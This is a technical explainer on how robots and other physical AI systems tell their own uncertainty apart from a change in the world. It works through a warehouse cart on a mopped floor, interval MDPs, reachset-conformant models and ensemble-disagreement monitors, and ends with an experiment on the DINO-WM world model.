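# Telling a robot's uncertainty apart from a changed world, and choosing the response

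## Background: what a robot does not know and what has changed around it

Before a robot, drone or automated vehicle brakes, turns or lifts something, a model inside it predicts what will follow, and the machine chooses its action based on that prediction. Engineers now call such machines physical AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) gives a longer definition in *Physical AI* and concedes that the field has not agreed on one. A prediction can fail because the robot never learned enough about its situation, or because the situation no longer follows the rules the robot learned. Competency awareness is a system's ability to judge, during operation, whether it can do its task under present conditions.

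Suppose a cart that carries pallets around a warehouse has a braking model, learned from thousands of stops, that predicts where the cart will come to rest given its speed, load and brake command. One morning the cart brakes for a crossing and rolls well past the predicted point. This part of the building may have a type of flooring the cart has never driven on, or the cart may have crossed this floor every day for a year and somebody has just mopped it.

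A single late stop could mean either that the flooring is new to the cart or that a familiar floor has been mopped, and the two call for different responses. On new flooring, the model is extrapolating from other surfaces, so the cart should slow down, leave more room and record each stop to improve later predictions. On the mopped floor, the cart already has plenty of data, but all of it comes from a dry floor. Because the dry stops were consistent, a safety margin computed from them will be narrow and centered on the wrong distance. Adding today's stops corrects this only slowly, since a handful of wet stops barely changes the average of thousands of dry ones. The cart should instead halt or switch to a model that fits a wet floor. A cart that confuses the two situations will either halt on every unfamiliar surface and do little work, or keep relying on a safety margin that is not valid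 on a wet floor.

### The basic terms

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that remains however much the system learns from the inputs it has. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about which of the models the system considers possible is the true one. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone might be equally unsure about both, but studying, for example with a dictionary, can resolve only the question about the word. Small bumps and play in the brakes scatter the cart's stopping points even on a floor it has crossed ten thousand times, and that scatter is aleatoric. After only a few stops on new flooring, many braking models are still possible. This uncertainty is epistemic, and practice reduces it.

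The mopped floor fits neither description well. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difficulty with another coin. From a run of tosses, one can estimate the coin's bias and put a confidence interval around the estimate. If somebody swaps the coin between two tosses, the interval no longer describes the coin being tossed. They argue that when such a swap can't be ruled out, assessing uncertainty becomes difficult or even impossible, and so does prediction. A more modest aim is to notice a swap soon after it happens. A runtime monitor, a program that watches the running system and raises an alarm when a stated condition fails, is designed to do this.

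Machine learning distinguishes covariate shift from concept shift. A model predicts an outcome y from an input x. In a model of a robot's motion, x is the present state together with the chosen action, and y is the next state. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the distribution of outcomes for each input, p(y | x), stays the same. Under concept shift, p(y | x) changes. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, apply these terms to learned robot dynamics. They observe that a change in dynamics is concept shift almost by definition, because the same state and action now lead to a different next state, while the states and actions themselves look much as before. Their example is a floor that turns slippery. A change in lighting is pure covariate shift, because it alters the camera image but not the physics.

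Structural change is narrower than concept shift. It is a change during deployment in how states and actions lead to outcomes, large enough that the true process falls outside the uncertainty set, the explicit collection of models the system treats as possible. Floors get a little smoother every week, but a sensibly built cart allows for that, so it isn't structural change. Model mismatch is broader and covers any true process outside the uncertainty set, whether it was always outside or moved there. A cart delivered with the wrong braking formula has a mismatched model even though nothing around it has changed.

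The two questions, whether the input is familiar and whether the rules are the same, are independent of each other, which gives four situations.

| | Same rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | The cart brakes with its usual load on its usual dry aisle. The stops scatter as they always have. | Somebody has mopped the aisle. The camera image looks ordinary, and the cart slides further (concept shift). |
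| Unfamiliar input | New lamps change how the aisle looks to the camera. The cart brakes as before (covariate shift). | The new lamps go in on the day a brake pad wears through. The image is new, and the same command now brakes less (both shifts). |

The new flooring belongs in the same cell as the lamps, provided that the cart's sensors register the surface. "Same rules" refers to the world, and wheels gripped that flooring the same way before the cart arrived. The cart just hasn't made the stops it needs to learn how they grip. Its predictions can therefore be badly wrong even though those rules have not changed. With the lamps, the input is also new, but the braking prediction may still be right.

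### One wet floor, several models

The right cell for a wet floor depends on the model. Suppose a fixed physical law p(s′ | s, a, μ) governs braking, where μ is the friction between wheel and floor, s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state.

If a cart measures friction, μ is one of its model's inputs. A wet floor then produces an unfamiliar input, a value of μ that the model has rarely or never received, but the law relating inputs to outcomes does not change.

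Without the sensor, the model can learn only an average over the floors on which the cart trained. If friction does not depend on the cart's state or action, that average is

p(s′ | s, a) = Σ_μ p(μ) · p(s′ | s, a, μ).

Mopping shifts p(μ) towards low friction, which changes the left-hand side even though the laws of physics stay the same. The same state and action now lead to different outcomes, so the same puddle counts as a change in the rules.

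A designer might instead leave out the sensor and give the cart a family of braking models, one for each friction value from damp concrete to dry rubber. If the wet floor's friction lies in that range, the true process is still inside the uncertainty set, so there is no structural change, and the next few stops show which models to discard. Spilled oil, with friction below the range, would be a structural change. If the warehouse has always had damp patches scattered at random, and the training stops include them in the usual proportion, they are aleatoric for a cart without a sensor, because they show up as ordinary scatter in its stops.

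This applies beyond floors. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are not absolute notions, and show two classes of data that overlap when the model has one feature but separate cleanly when it has two. The extra feature removes randomness, but the richer model needs more data to fit. They cite Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who wrote in 2009 that the two terms are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis". *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) adds that some randomness is irreducible only relative to the chosen model, while some belongs to the underlying theory. The randomness in floor friction is plainly of the first kind, which a richer model could resolve.

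The same event can even fall into different cells for two models in one system. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) considers a car that drives onto ice with a driving model tuned for normal roads, so the ice is a mismatch for that model. The paper adds a calibration layer that treats ice as one more input. This layer takes the vehicle's velocity, its action and a camera image with the surfaces labelled, and uses data from earlier drives to determine how large the driving model's errors tend to be in each kind of situation. The method needs data from ice somewhere, and it assumes that ice is equally slippery everywhere. If the car meets ice that looks like the recorded ice but grips less, the calibration layer itself faces concept shift.

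Having a sensor is also not enough. Khan and Šiljak rank disturbances by how they reach a model's inputs. Unusual actions reach the model directly, changed friction shows only in how objects move from one camera frame to the next, and a shove that no sensor registers cannot be identified. Even when the inputs contain the evidence, the model may not use it. The training data in their experiments had only one friction value, so a predictor could fit the data perfectly without encoding friction. An engineer therefore has to establish which quantities the model uses before asking whether the rules have changed.

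### Two meanings of "epistemic"

Authors use "epistemic" in a narrow sense and a wide one, often without saying which. The narrow sense covers ignorance about which model in a given collection is right. The wide sense covers any gap between the model and reality, including one caused by a mopped floor. *TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) uses the wide sense. It counts corrupted sensor readings as aleatoric and any mismatch in dynamics, such as changed friction or mass, as epistemic. Marques and Berenson likewise write that model mismatch "will introduce epistemic uncertainty".

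The standard introduction to the subject, by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, allows both readings. It divides epistemic uncertainty into two parts: the gap between the learned predictor and the best predictor in the class the learner searches, and the gap between that best predictor and the ideal one, which might lie outside the class. It then notes that most methods assume the class is adequate and so ignore the second gap. A paper can therefore define epistemic uncertainty to include both gaps but measure only the first, without any visible contradiction.

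Other papers find the vocabulary even more confused. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that influential work on deep learning by Gal and Kendall in 2016 and 2017 gave "aleatoric" and "epistemic" several meanings each. It criticizes as misleading the suggestion that epistemic uncertainty rises away from the training data while aleatoric uncertainty does not. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the dichotomy, compares two definitions of epistemic uncertainty in a simple example. One measures disagreement among candidate models and the other measures the size of the set of models still possible, so the same state of knowledge can have maximal epistemic uncertainty under one definition and minimal under the other.

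From here on, "epistemic uncertainty" is used narrowly to mean not knowing which model in the uncertainty set is the true one. Model mismatch means that the true process lies outside the set, and structural change means that it moved outside during deployment. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, where an alarm signals that the environment lies outside a set of plausible models. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) also makes it, reserving "ontological" uncertainty for doubt about whether the variables, categories and class of models are adequate. The narrow sense is preferable in practice because more data of the same kind reduces epistemic uncertainty but can't fix a set that leaves out the truth, and may make the system more confident in the wrong answer.

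### A short history of competency awareness

In January 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML). DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) illustrates the aim with a rider who must choose between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that it tells people from objects in such conditions with 90 percent accuracy, based on more than 1,000 attempts. The other reports 99 percent accuracy, based on fewer than 100. The number of attempts matters because an accuracy figure based on a short record is less certain, which is epistemic uncertainty in the narrow sense. Neither number shows whether tonight's rain resembles the rain on earlier drives. The programme, which DARPA's *CAML* page now lists as complete, also aimed for systems that could recognise the conditions under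 which they learned a skill and the situations to which their strategies apply.

In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) want to compute ratings of a system's "machine self-confidence" from statistics available to its planning software. Hutchins and colleagues had proposed the idea earlier, but people had to set their ratings by hand for each context. Israelsen and colleagues split self-confidence into five factors and call their version factorized machine self-confidence. The factors are whether the system has understood what its user wants, whether its model matches the world, whether its planning algorithm is good enough for the problem, whether the likely outcomes are acceptable, and how the system has done on similar tasks before. Their running example is a doughnut delivery truck that has to cross a road network without meeting a motorcycle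 gang.

They work out two factors in detail, the one for likely outcomes and the one for the planning algorithm. A wet floor would show up most directly in the model factor, which compares predicted events with observed ones, but they leave that factor largely to future work. Even a finished version would not identify the cause of a drop, because by their own account the factor should also drop when a designer gives the truck a coarser representation of space and time, even though the world has not changed.

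Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, estimate the probability that a vehicle's image classifier is right about what its camera shows. They multiply the classifier's own probability for its answer by an estimate of the probability that the image resembles the training images, which they base on how well a second network can reconstruct the image. They also map which regions of the image look unfamiliar.

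The test took place in a simulated lunar landscape containing astronauts and structures that were absent from the classifier's training data, with 50 runs for each controller. With no competency information, the vehicle collided in 70 percent of runs and reached its goal in 62 percent. Another controller used only the overall score, backing up and turning whenever the score fell. It cut collisions to 4 percent of runs, but it reached the goal in only 10 percent and ran out of time in the rest. Adding the map let a planner discard paths through unfamiliar regions, so the vehicle could keep moving toward the goal. It reached the goal in every run, and collisions stayed at 4 percent. However, the score is based on images, so a mopped floor that is still wet but looks dry would score well.

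A low competency score does not show what caused it. In *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, Pohland and Tomlin (2025) tested whether a language model that accepts images could identify the cause. They used images with six known causes of low competency: unfamiliar content, altered brightness, contrast or saturation, noise, and pixelation. The model's explanations were correct about 19 percent of the time, little better than the one in six it would have scored by answering "pixelation" every time. It did well on pixelation and badly on nearly everything else. Showing it a similar image with a high score raised accuracy to roughly a third, and fine-tuning on a few thousand worked examples brought it close to 100 percent. The fine-tuning result is encouraging for faults that have been listed and illustrated in advance, but all six causes are properties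 of the image, and none is a change in the dynamics.

Some causes are hard to identify because they mask each other. *Breaking the Epistemic Trap* (2026) describes a robot that drifts off course because of a loose wheel. From the robot's perspective, the drift could mean that it is wrong about where it is or that its locomotion is faulty. It needs to know how it moves to estimate its position, but it also needs to know its position to learn how it moves.

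### Three ways to respond

Even when a robot should respond cautiously either way, the cause of the trouble can matter, and it mattered a good deal in one set of simulated manipulation experiments. Kumar and colleagues gave a robot one signal for corrupted sensor readings, which triggered a clean-up of the readings, and another for mismatched dynamics, which triggered weaker commands. A second controller had the same signals but applied both remedies whenever either signal fired. With sensor and dynamics disturbances combined, the controller that matched remedy to cause completed 80.4 percent of tasks, against 59.4 percent for the second controller and 44.6 percent with no intervention. When only the dynamics had shifted, the second controller did worse than no intervention in every condition tested, because it also applied a remedy for the wrong fault. The clean-up used the simulator's true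 state, which no physical robot has, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

The cart can respond in three broad ways. Control with a bounded risk of failure keeps it working under a chance constraint, which requires a safety condition, such as stopping short of the crossing, to hold with at least a stated probability. A conservative fallback replaces the normal controller with simpler, more cautious behaviour, such as slowing or stopping. Adapting the model means refitting it to the world as it is now and then establishing again which guarantees hold.

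## Writing down what the model leaves uncertain

Before anyone can test whether the cart's world has changed, a designer has to write down the uncertainty set, which is the range of variation that counts as unchanged. A structural change would have to fall outside this set. Without it, data could not contradict the claim "the floor is different today", because no two stops are identical.

Kurečka and colleagues test a robust model rather than the model's single best estimate. They point out that an estimate learned from finitely many stops is almost certainly a little wrong, so an alarm against it would nearly always be justified before the monitor had seen anything. For each history h of states and actions, a robust model gives a set δ(h) of probability distributions over the next state. The environment is consistent with the model if its true next-state distribution lies in δ(h) after every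 history that can occur. That distribution may differ from one moment to the next as long as it stays in the set, so the model allows for ordinary wear.

### A range for every probability

One way to write such a set starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of decisions with partly random outcomes. An MDP has a list of states, a list of actions available in each state, and a probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Many MDPs also include a reward for each state and action, but for safety it is often enough to know how likely the system is to reach a goal or a hazard.

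Kurečka and colleagues use a small MDP as their running example. A robot stands on a line of numbered cells and can try to move left or right. The intended move succeeds with probability 0.75, and otherwise the robot slips one cell the opposite way. They widen each probability by 0.1 in both directions, so the success probability can be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.85 and the slip probability anywhere from 0.15 to 0.35. The result is an interval MDP, which gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound instead of a single value. The uncertainty set contains every choice of probabilities within these bounds that adds up to one.

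In the example's real environment, a wind that the model omits shifts 0.2 of probability towards the right-hand neighbour. Moves to the right therefore succeed with probability 0.95 and moves to the left with probability 0.55, both outside the allowed range. This is a structural change only if the wind started after the robot began work.

Interval MDPs are a special case of robust MDPs, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys for readers from both AI and formal verification. In a robust MDP, the set of possible transition probabilities can also limit the total error of each distribution, list a handful of possible environments, or require one probability to be exactly twice another. Intervals are popular largely because they are easy to compute with. When the set is convex and each state and action has its own separate constraints, evaluating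 a policy under the standard discounted-reward objective takes polynomial time. If constraints can link different states, the same problem is NP-hard. Separate constraints, however, allow combinations no real building would produce, such as a headwind in cell 4 and a tailwind in cell 5.

Verification treats the set as a game. The robot chooses an action, and an imagined adversary, which the literature calls nature, chooses the admitted probabilities that are worst for the robot. Let V(s) be the guaranteed chance of reaching the goal from state s. The algorithm, robust value iteration, sets V to 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and then repeats the update

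V(s) ← max over a of [ min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · V(s′) ]

until the values settle. Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of admitted distributions for state s and action a. For intervals the inner minimum is simple. Nature first gives every next state its lower bound, then hands the leftover probability to the worst next states until they reach their upper bounds. Suppose the robot tries to move left, where the guaranteed chance is 0.9, and a slip would take it right, where the chance is 0.4. The lower bounds use up 0.65 + 0.15 = 0.80, and the remaining 0.20 all goes to the slip, which ends at 0.35. The guaranteed value is 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.725, against 0.775 at the best estimate.

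A whole trip shows the effect better. Add two things that are not in the original example, a charger in cell 1 and an open stairwell in cell 13, and let the robot start in cell 10 and always try to move left. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, its chance of reaching the charger before the stairwell is

(1 − r³) / (1 − r¹²), where r = (1 − p)/p.

At the best estimate, p = 0.75, the chance is 96 percent. The worst case in the set is p = 0.65 in every cell, which gives 84 percent, so verification proves a chance of at least 84 percent for every process in the set. That includes processes where p varies between cells, or between two visits to the same cell. Varying p between visits doesn't lower the bound because, for sets with separate constraints, the worst case is the same whether or not p must stay fixed (a result by Iyengar that Suilen and colleagues restate). In the wind, p is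 0.55 and the chance is 50 percent. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the wind because that process is outside the set.

### What an interval costs in data

Kurečka and colleagues chose their band of ±0.1 by hand. More often the ranges come from counting. The robot tries an action n times in a state and records how often each next state followed. The observed proportion is the estimate, and a statistical inequality supplies the margin around it. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* has a convenient statement of the usual choice, Hoeffding's inequality, for a single transition. As *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) sets it out, with c for the margin,

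Pr( |observed proportion − true probability| ≥ c ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nc²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95 percent confidence, and solving for n gives n = ln(2/0.05) / (2c²). The sample sizes below are calculated from this formula, not taken from the cited papers. A margin of ±0.1 requires 185 trials of one transition, and ±0.05 requires 738. Halving the margin quadruples the number of trials needed.

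A proof about a whole trip needs all the intervals to be correct. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) splits the permitted error equally among the unknown transitions. The chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of each interval's chance of being wrong (the union bound), so it stays within the permitted error. With m unknown probabilities, the formula becomes n = ln(2m/0.05) / (2c²).

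| Probabilities to cover at once | Trials of each for ±0.1 | Trials of each for ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 738 |
| 22 | 339 | 1,356 |
| 100 | 415 | 1,659 |
| 1,000 | 530 | 2,120 |
| 10,000 | 645 | 2,580 |

The row for 22 is the line with the charger and the stairwell, where the robot can move in two directions from each of eleven cells. Each move adds only one unknown probability, because the chance of a slip is one minus the chance of success. The number of trials needed per probability grows slowly, with the logarithm of m, but the robot has to collect that many for every probability. The small line needs 7,458 moves for intervals of ±0.1, and a model with 10,000 unknown probabilities could need around 6.5 million. These totals assume the robot can try every move equally often. A working cart crosses some aisles hourly and others once a month, so the intervals for the quiet aisles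 stay wide.

A guarantee built this way contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The 84 percent describes chance in the outcome of a trip, which is aleatoric uncertainty. The 95 percent is the confidence that the ranges estimated from the data contain the true process, so it concerns epistemic uncertainty.

Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it has to hold whatever the true probability is. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) favors Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are computed from the binomial distribution and are typically tighter. For a success rate near 0.75, the normal approximation reaches ±0.1 after about 73 trials. A Clopper–Pearson interval needs slightly more, but still less than half as many as Hoeffding's inequality.

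Using the model's structure reduces the number of trials needed even more. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) writes the transition probabilities as expressions in a few shared parameters, so each trial gives information about many transitions. The resulting uncertainty sets are much tighter than those from separate intervals. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) achieves a similar reduction when the state consists of several variables whose behaviour can be learned in smaller pieces. If a designer assumes that the success probability on the line is the same in every cell and in both directions, all moves count as trials of one probability, and 185 trials are enough, compared with 7,458 for separate intervals.

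The assumption behind such a saving can fail without this showing in the pooled data. Suppose that, in the wind, a robot succeeds in 95 percent of its moves in one direction and 55 percent in the other. If it tries left and right equally often, its overall success rate is 75 percent. The pooled interval would lie around 0.75 and miss the true success rate for both directions.

An interval's guarantee also depends on when it is computed. Many learning procedures compute the intervals, check whether they are narrow enough, and collect more data until they are. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) explains that a 95 percent interval has its stated guarantee only for a sample size fixed in advance. A procedure that stops once the interval is narrow enough can stop just when the interval is wrong.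 The paper finds this flaw in six earlier works and concludes that it invalidates their correctness proofs. It instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all valid together, however long the data keep arriving. This needn't require more samples, since the paper's tool needed on average 50 times fewer than the previous best. Monitors that place bets against the model rely on the same kind of anytime-valid guarantee.

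Counting also can't establish which outcomes are possible. If the cart makes 738 stops without rolling into the crossing, Hoeffding's inequality still allows a true probability of up to 5 percent. Kueffner and colleagues note that without either a list of possible next states or a lower limit on non-zero probabilities, no finite sample rules out a rare unseen outcome, and guarantees over an unlimited future are impossible in general. A designer has to supply the list or the limit. Listing an outcome as impossible is a strong assumption, because a single occurrence proves the model wrong.

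### A set that must contain every recording

Dividing a warehouse floor into cells is natural enough, but brake pressure and stopping distance vary continuously. For such quantities an engineer can state the uncertainty as a set of predicted outputs. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, define the reachable set of a model at time step k as all the outputs it can produce at that step, for a given starting state and sequence of commands, under every disturbance the model allows. A model is reachset-conformant if its reachable set contains the real system's reachable set at every time step and in every possible test case:

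𝒴ₖ(real system) ⊆ 𝒴ₖ(model).

If no reachable set of the model touches the unsafe region, such as any position beyond the line before the crossing, the real cart can't get there. This check gives a yes or no answer for everything the set allows, whereas interval MDPs give a probability of success.

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) describe how to build such a model in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*. The engineer starts with an ordinary model, derived from physics or fitted to data, that makes a single prediction, then adds bounded unknowns wherever the model may be wrong, such as in the friction coefficient or the pressure reading. A linear program (an optimisation with linear constraints, which computers solve quickly) then finds bounds that keep the predicted sets small but large enough to contain every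 recorded measurement.

The researchers tested this on a car brake mounted on a test bench. Each of the eight tests recorded one hard braking from the equivalent of 100 km/h, over 100 time steps of 0.015 seconds. The tests differed in temperature and in the state of the disk, which was sprayed with water in some tests and left to corrode for several days in others. A conventional workflow would fit a separate model to each combination of conditions, and even a coarse division gives 96 combinations. When the researchers fitted one conventional model to six of the tests, its mean-square pressure error was more than seven times that of the worst individually fitted model. A single reachset-conformant model built from the same six tests enclosed all eight. However, the two tests not used to build it were easy to enclose, because both used a dry disk at moderate starting temperatures, while the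 six included the wet and corroded disks.

Contact with a surface is harder to model because the dynamics switch at the moment of impact. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, had two small robot arms strike a rigid plane at seven speeds, five times each. They gave the model separate unknowns for free motion, for contact and for the switch between them. They wanted a model simple enough to verify, with linear dynamics in each phase, so the unknowns have to cover whatever this simple model leaves out.

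Reachset conformance checks each time step separately, so it can accept sequences that the model could never produce. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a pendulum at rest that receives one push, which moves its angle to either +a or −a. In the model, the angle is then the same at the next two steps. The reachable set at each of those steps is {−a, +a}, so a monitor that detects change by checking only whether each angle is in its set would accept +a followed by −a, even though no single push explains that sequence. Trace conformance is stricter. It requires the model to reproduce the whole output sequence, so requirements about the order of events that hold for the model also hold for the real system. Simulation conformance requires the model to reproduce the internal states as well, which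 an engineer can check only if sensors measure them.

### Finite recordings do not prove conformance

The definition of reachset conformance covers every possible test case and everything the real system could do in it, but recordings cover only a few cases and one outcome for each run. Lützow and Althoff therefore say that engineers can check conformance for the recorded samples but can't prove it in general. An enclosing model may be missing behaviour that the tests did not provoke.

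Statistics narrows the gap. In the brake study, Lützow and colleagues show that under some technical conditions the expected probability that a new test stays inside the predicted sets throughout is at least

1 − (number of fitted parameters) / (number of tests + 1).

With six fitted parameters, for example, eight tests guarantee only a third, and guaranteeing 95 percent takes 119. The researchers describe their eight tests as enough to demonstrate the workflow but far too few for a useful guarantee. The bound is also an average over the sets of tests the engineers might have recorded, so an unlucky set can fall below it.

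The bound requires the new test to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference. All eight brake tests followed the same pressure command, so the bound doesn't extend to a driver who pumps the pedal. More importantly, exchangeability assumes that the world hasn't changed. The formula describes how often the real system should leave its predicted sets in an unchanged world, which a test for change can use as its baseline. After a change, the bound is no longer guaranteed, and rebuilding the set takes new recordings.

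### How wide to make the set

The example of the robot on the line shows why the choice of width matters. The table uses the same trip from cell 10 and the same 22 probabilities. Each probability has a best estimate of 0.75, and the overall confidence is 95 percent.

| Margin | Guaranteed chance of reaching the charger | Moves needed to learn the set | The wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 | 92% | 29,832 | outside the set |
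| ±0.1 | 84% | 7,458 | outside the set |
| ±0.2 | 50% | 1,870 | inside the set |

Suppose the site requires an 80 percent chance of success. With a margin of ±0.2, the robot must refuse the trip every day, including calm days when its actual chance is 96 percent. The wide set also prevents a monitor from detecting the wind. The set includes success probabilities of both 0.55 and 0.95, so the monitor can't raise an alarm at either value without breaking its guarantee on false alarms. Tang and Althoff similarly argue, in their work on reachable sets, that an overly conservative model can't give accurate verification results. If the predicted stopping positions cover half the aisle, verification will reject many safe manoeuvres.

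Writing down a narrower set than the data support leads to false alarms. After 185 trials at a success rate of 0.75, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.03. A designer who writes ±0.02 will leave the true probability outside the set about half the time. When that happens, a good monitor will eventually raise an alarm even though the floor has not changed, and the engineer who investigates will find only that the original estimate was rough. In some methods the problem shows up earlier. Lützow and Althoff note that if engineers set the noise bounds too low in advance, there may be no model parameters that fit the recordings.

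A set as narrow as the data allow can be too narrow, because a Hoeffding margin describes only the average success probability over the trials. If the robot's grip varies with the seasons, so that its success probability drifts between 0.72 and 0.78, about two million trials will pin down the yearly average to within ±0.001, but on most days the true probability will be outside that range. The designer needs to add an allowance for the variation that the robot is supposed to cope with. The size of that allowance depends on the job and can't be determined by collecting more data. The brake researchers included wet disks in their tests, which made water on the disk part of normal operation. If they had tested only dry disks, the predicted sets could have been smaller and the safety margins tighter, but a wet disk might have counted as a structural change.

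## What a model's own confidence can and cannot reveal

Intervals and reachable sets suit models that an engineer can write down. Many newer robots instead plan with a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change in response to each action. It is hard to write an explicit uncertainty set for a network that predicts camera images, so engineers often use ensemble disagreement. They train several copies of the network and treat the spread of their predictions as epistemic uncertainty.

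For the cart, an engineer might train three braking models on the same recorded stops, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Each model then receives the same input x, made up of speed, load and brake command. With f_m(x) for the prediction of model m, f̄(x) for the average prediction and M for the number of models, the spread is

D(x) = √[ (1/M) · Σ_m ‖f_m(x) − f̄(x)‖² ].

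On the usual aisle, the models might predict stopping distances of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.08. With a load twice as heavy as any in the training data, they might predict 1.4, 2.0 and 2.9 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.62. Training brought the three models' predictions close together where the data included stops, but did not constrain them elsewhere.

Some predictors output a distribution over next states, and part of its spread is ordinary randomness. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, remove that part by pooling the distributions from the members of an ensemble, computing the entropy of the pool (a measure of how spread out it is), and subtracting the members' average entropy. If every member predicts the same distribution, the result is zero, however wide that distribution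 is.

Some methods stop an imagined trajectory once disagreement grows too large, some subtract the disagreement from the predicted reward, and others block the action.

### The assumption that a new world looks new

Suppose somebody mops the aisle. The speed, load and brake command are the same as yesterday, so the three models again predict 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 metres, with a spread of 0.08. The cart rolls 3.2 metres. The residual, which is the difference between the mean prediction and the observed distance, is 1.2 metres, but the spread has not changed.

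Khan and Šiljak point out that using disagreement as a warning takes two assumptions, of which the literature usually states only one, that the members differ where training data were thin. The unstated assumption is that a new world will show up as a new input. A line of algebra shows how much depends on it. Once training ends the members are fixed, so D depends on x and nothing else. An alarm that fires when D(x) exceeds a threshold c therefore has probability

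Pr(alarm) = Σ_x p(x) · 1[D(x) > c],

where 1[…] equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. The distribution of outcomes, p(y | x), does not appear. Under pure concept shift p(x) stays the same, so the alarm fires exactly as often as it did before the change, however many members the ensemble has.

Real changes rarely leave the inputs unaffected. A cart that overshoots its target ends up in unusual places, which then changes its inputs too. Only experiments can show whether disagreement reflects this indirect evidence.

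### A slippery floor in simulation

Khan and Šiljak tested it on DINO-WM, a world model built on a frozen image encoder. The encoder turns each camera frame into a list of numbers called features. A trained predictor uses the features of three successive frames, the position and velocity of the robot's pusher, and the action to predict the features of the next frame. The task was Push-T, in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a flat surface.

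An error in feature space has no obvious physical size, so the researchers also trained a probe, a small network that converts features into the block's position. They could then measure physical error as the distance in pixels between the predicted and true positions. For scale, the crossbar of the T-shaped block is 120 pixels long.

The experiment used three trained predictors and 200 pairs of simulated rollouts for each condition. Both rollouts in a pair had the same starting state and actions, but the world changed partway through one of them. The predictors forecast one step ahead from real frames, which gave them ample opportunity to register the change. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value in the unchanged rollout.

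| Change in the world | Physical error | Residual in feature space | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, on which the block keeps sliding | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Friction between pusher and block raised from 0 to 2 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden 80-pixel shove, at the step when it happens | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the predictions became almost three times worse while the members agreed more closely than before. With an alarm threshold that gave false alarms in 5 percent of unchanged rollouts, disagreement flagged only 2 percent of the slippery ones. Disagreement could not have responded to the shove at the step when it happened, because no frame showed it yet. Two steps later, when the displaced block was in full view, disagreement had fallen to 0.74. At the same false-alarm rate, the residual flagged 85 percent of the rollouts with a shove.

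Disagreement between the models rose most, to 1.13, after a change in lighting that did not affect the physics. A robot that slowed down whenever its models disagreed would therefore be more cautious under new lighting than on a slippery floor.

The block moved almost twice as far per step on the slippery floor, and disagreement normally rises with the block's motion, so the fall in disagreement did not come from the block moving less. When Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with equal motion, the fall became larger.

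### Why the predictors agreed

The frozen features contained the evidence, but the predictors did not use it. The probe could read the block's position from the features to within 2.7 pixels, while the sliding block typically travelled 46 pixels across the three input frames. A small classifier given the same features could also tell slippery rollouts from ordinary ones, though imperfectly, scoring 0.77 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

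Khan and Šiljak then replaced the predictors' two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which erased all motion from the history. On the slippery floor, this changed the prediction error by less than 3 percent, and the publicly released version of DINO-WM did slightly better without the motion. Replacing the earlier frames with ones from a different rollout raised error by 6 to 65 percent and disagreement by about a quarter. The predictors used the content of the earlier frames but made little use of the block's motion between them.

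In training on the ordinary floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current frame and the action almost determine the next frame. All three predictors learned to rely on this shortcut, and they all failed in the same way when it stopped working. Training on several kinds of floor would probably prevent this failure, but Khan and Šiljak expect the same problem with anything else that stays constant in the training data.

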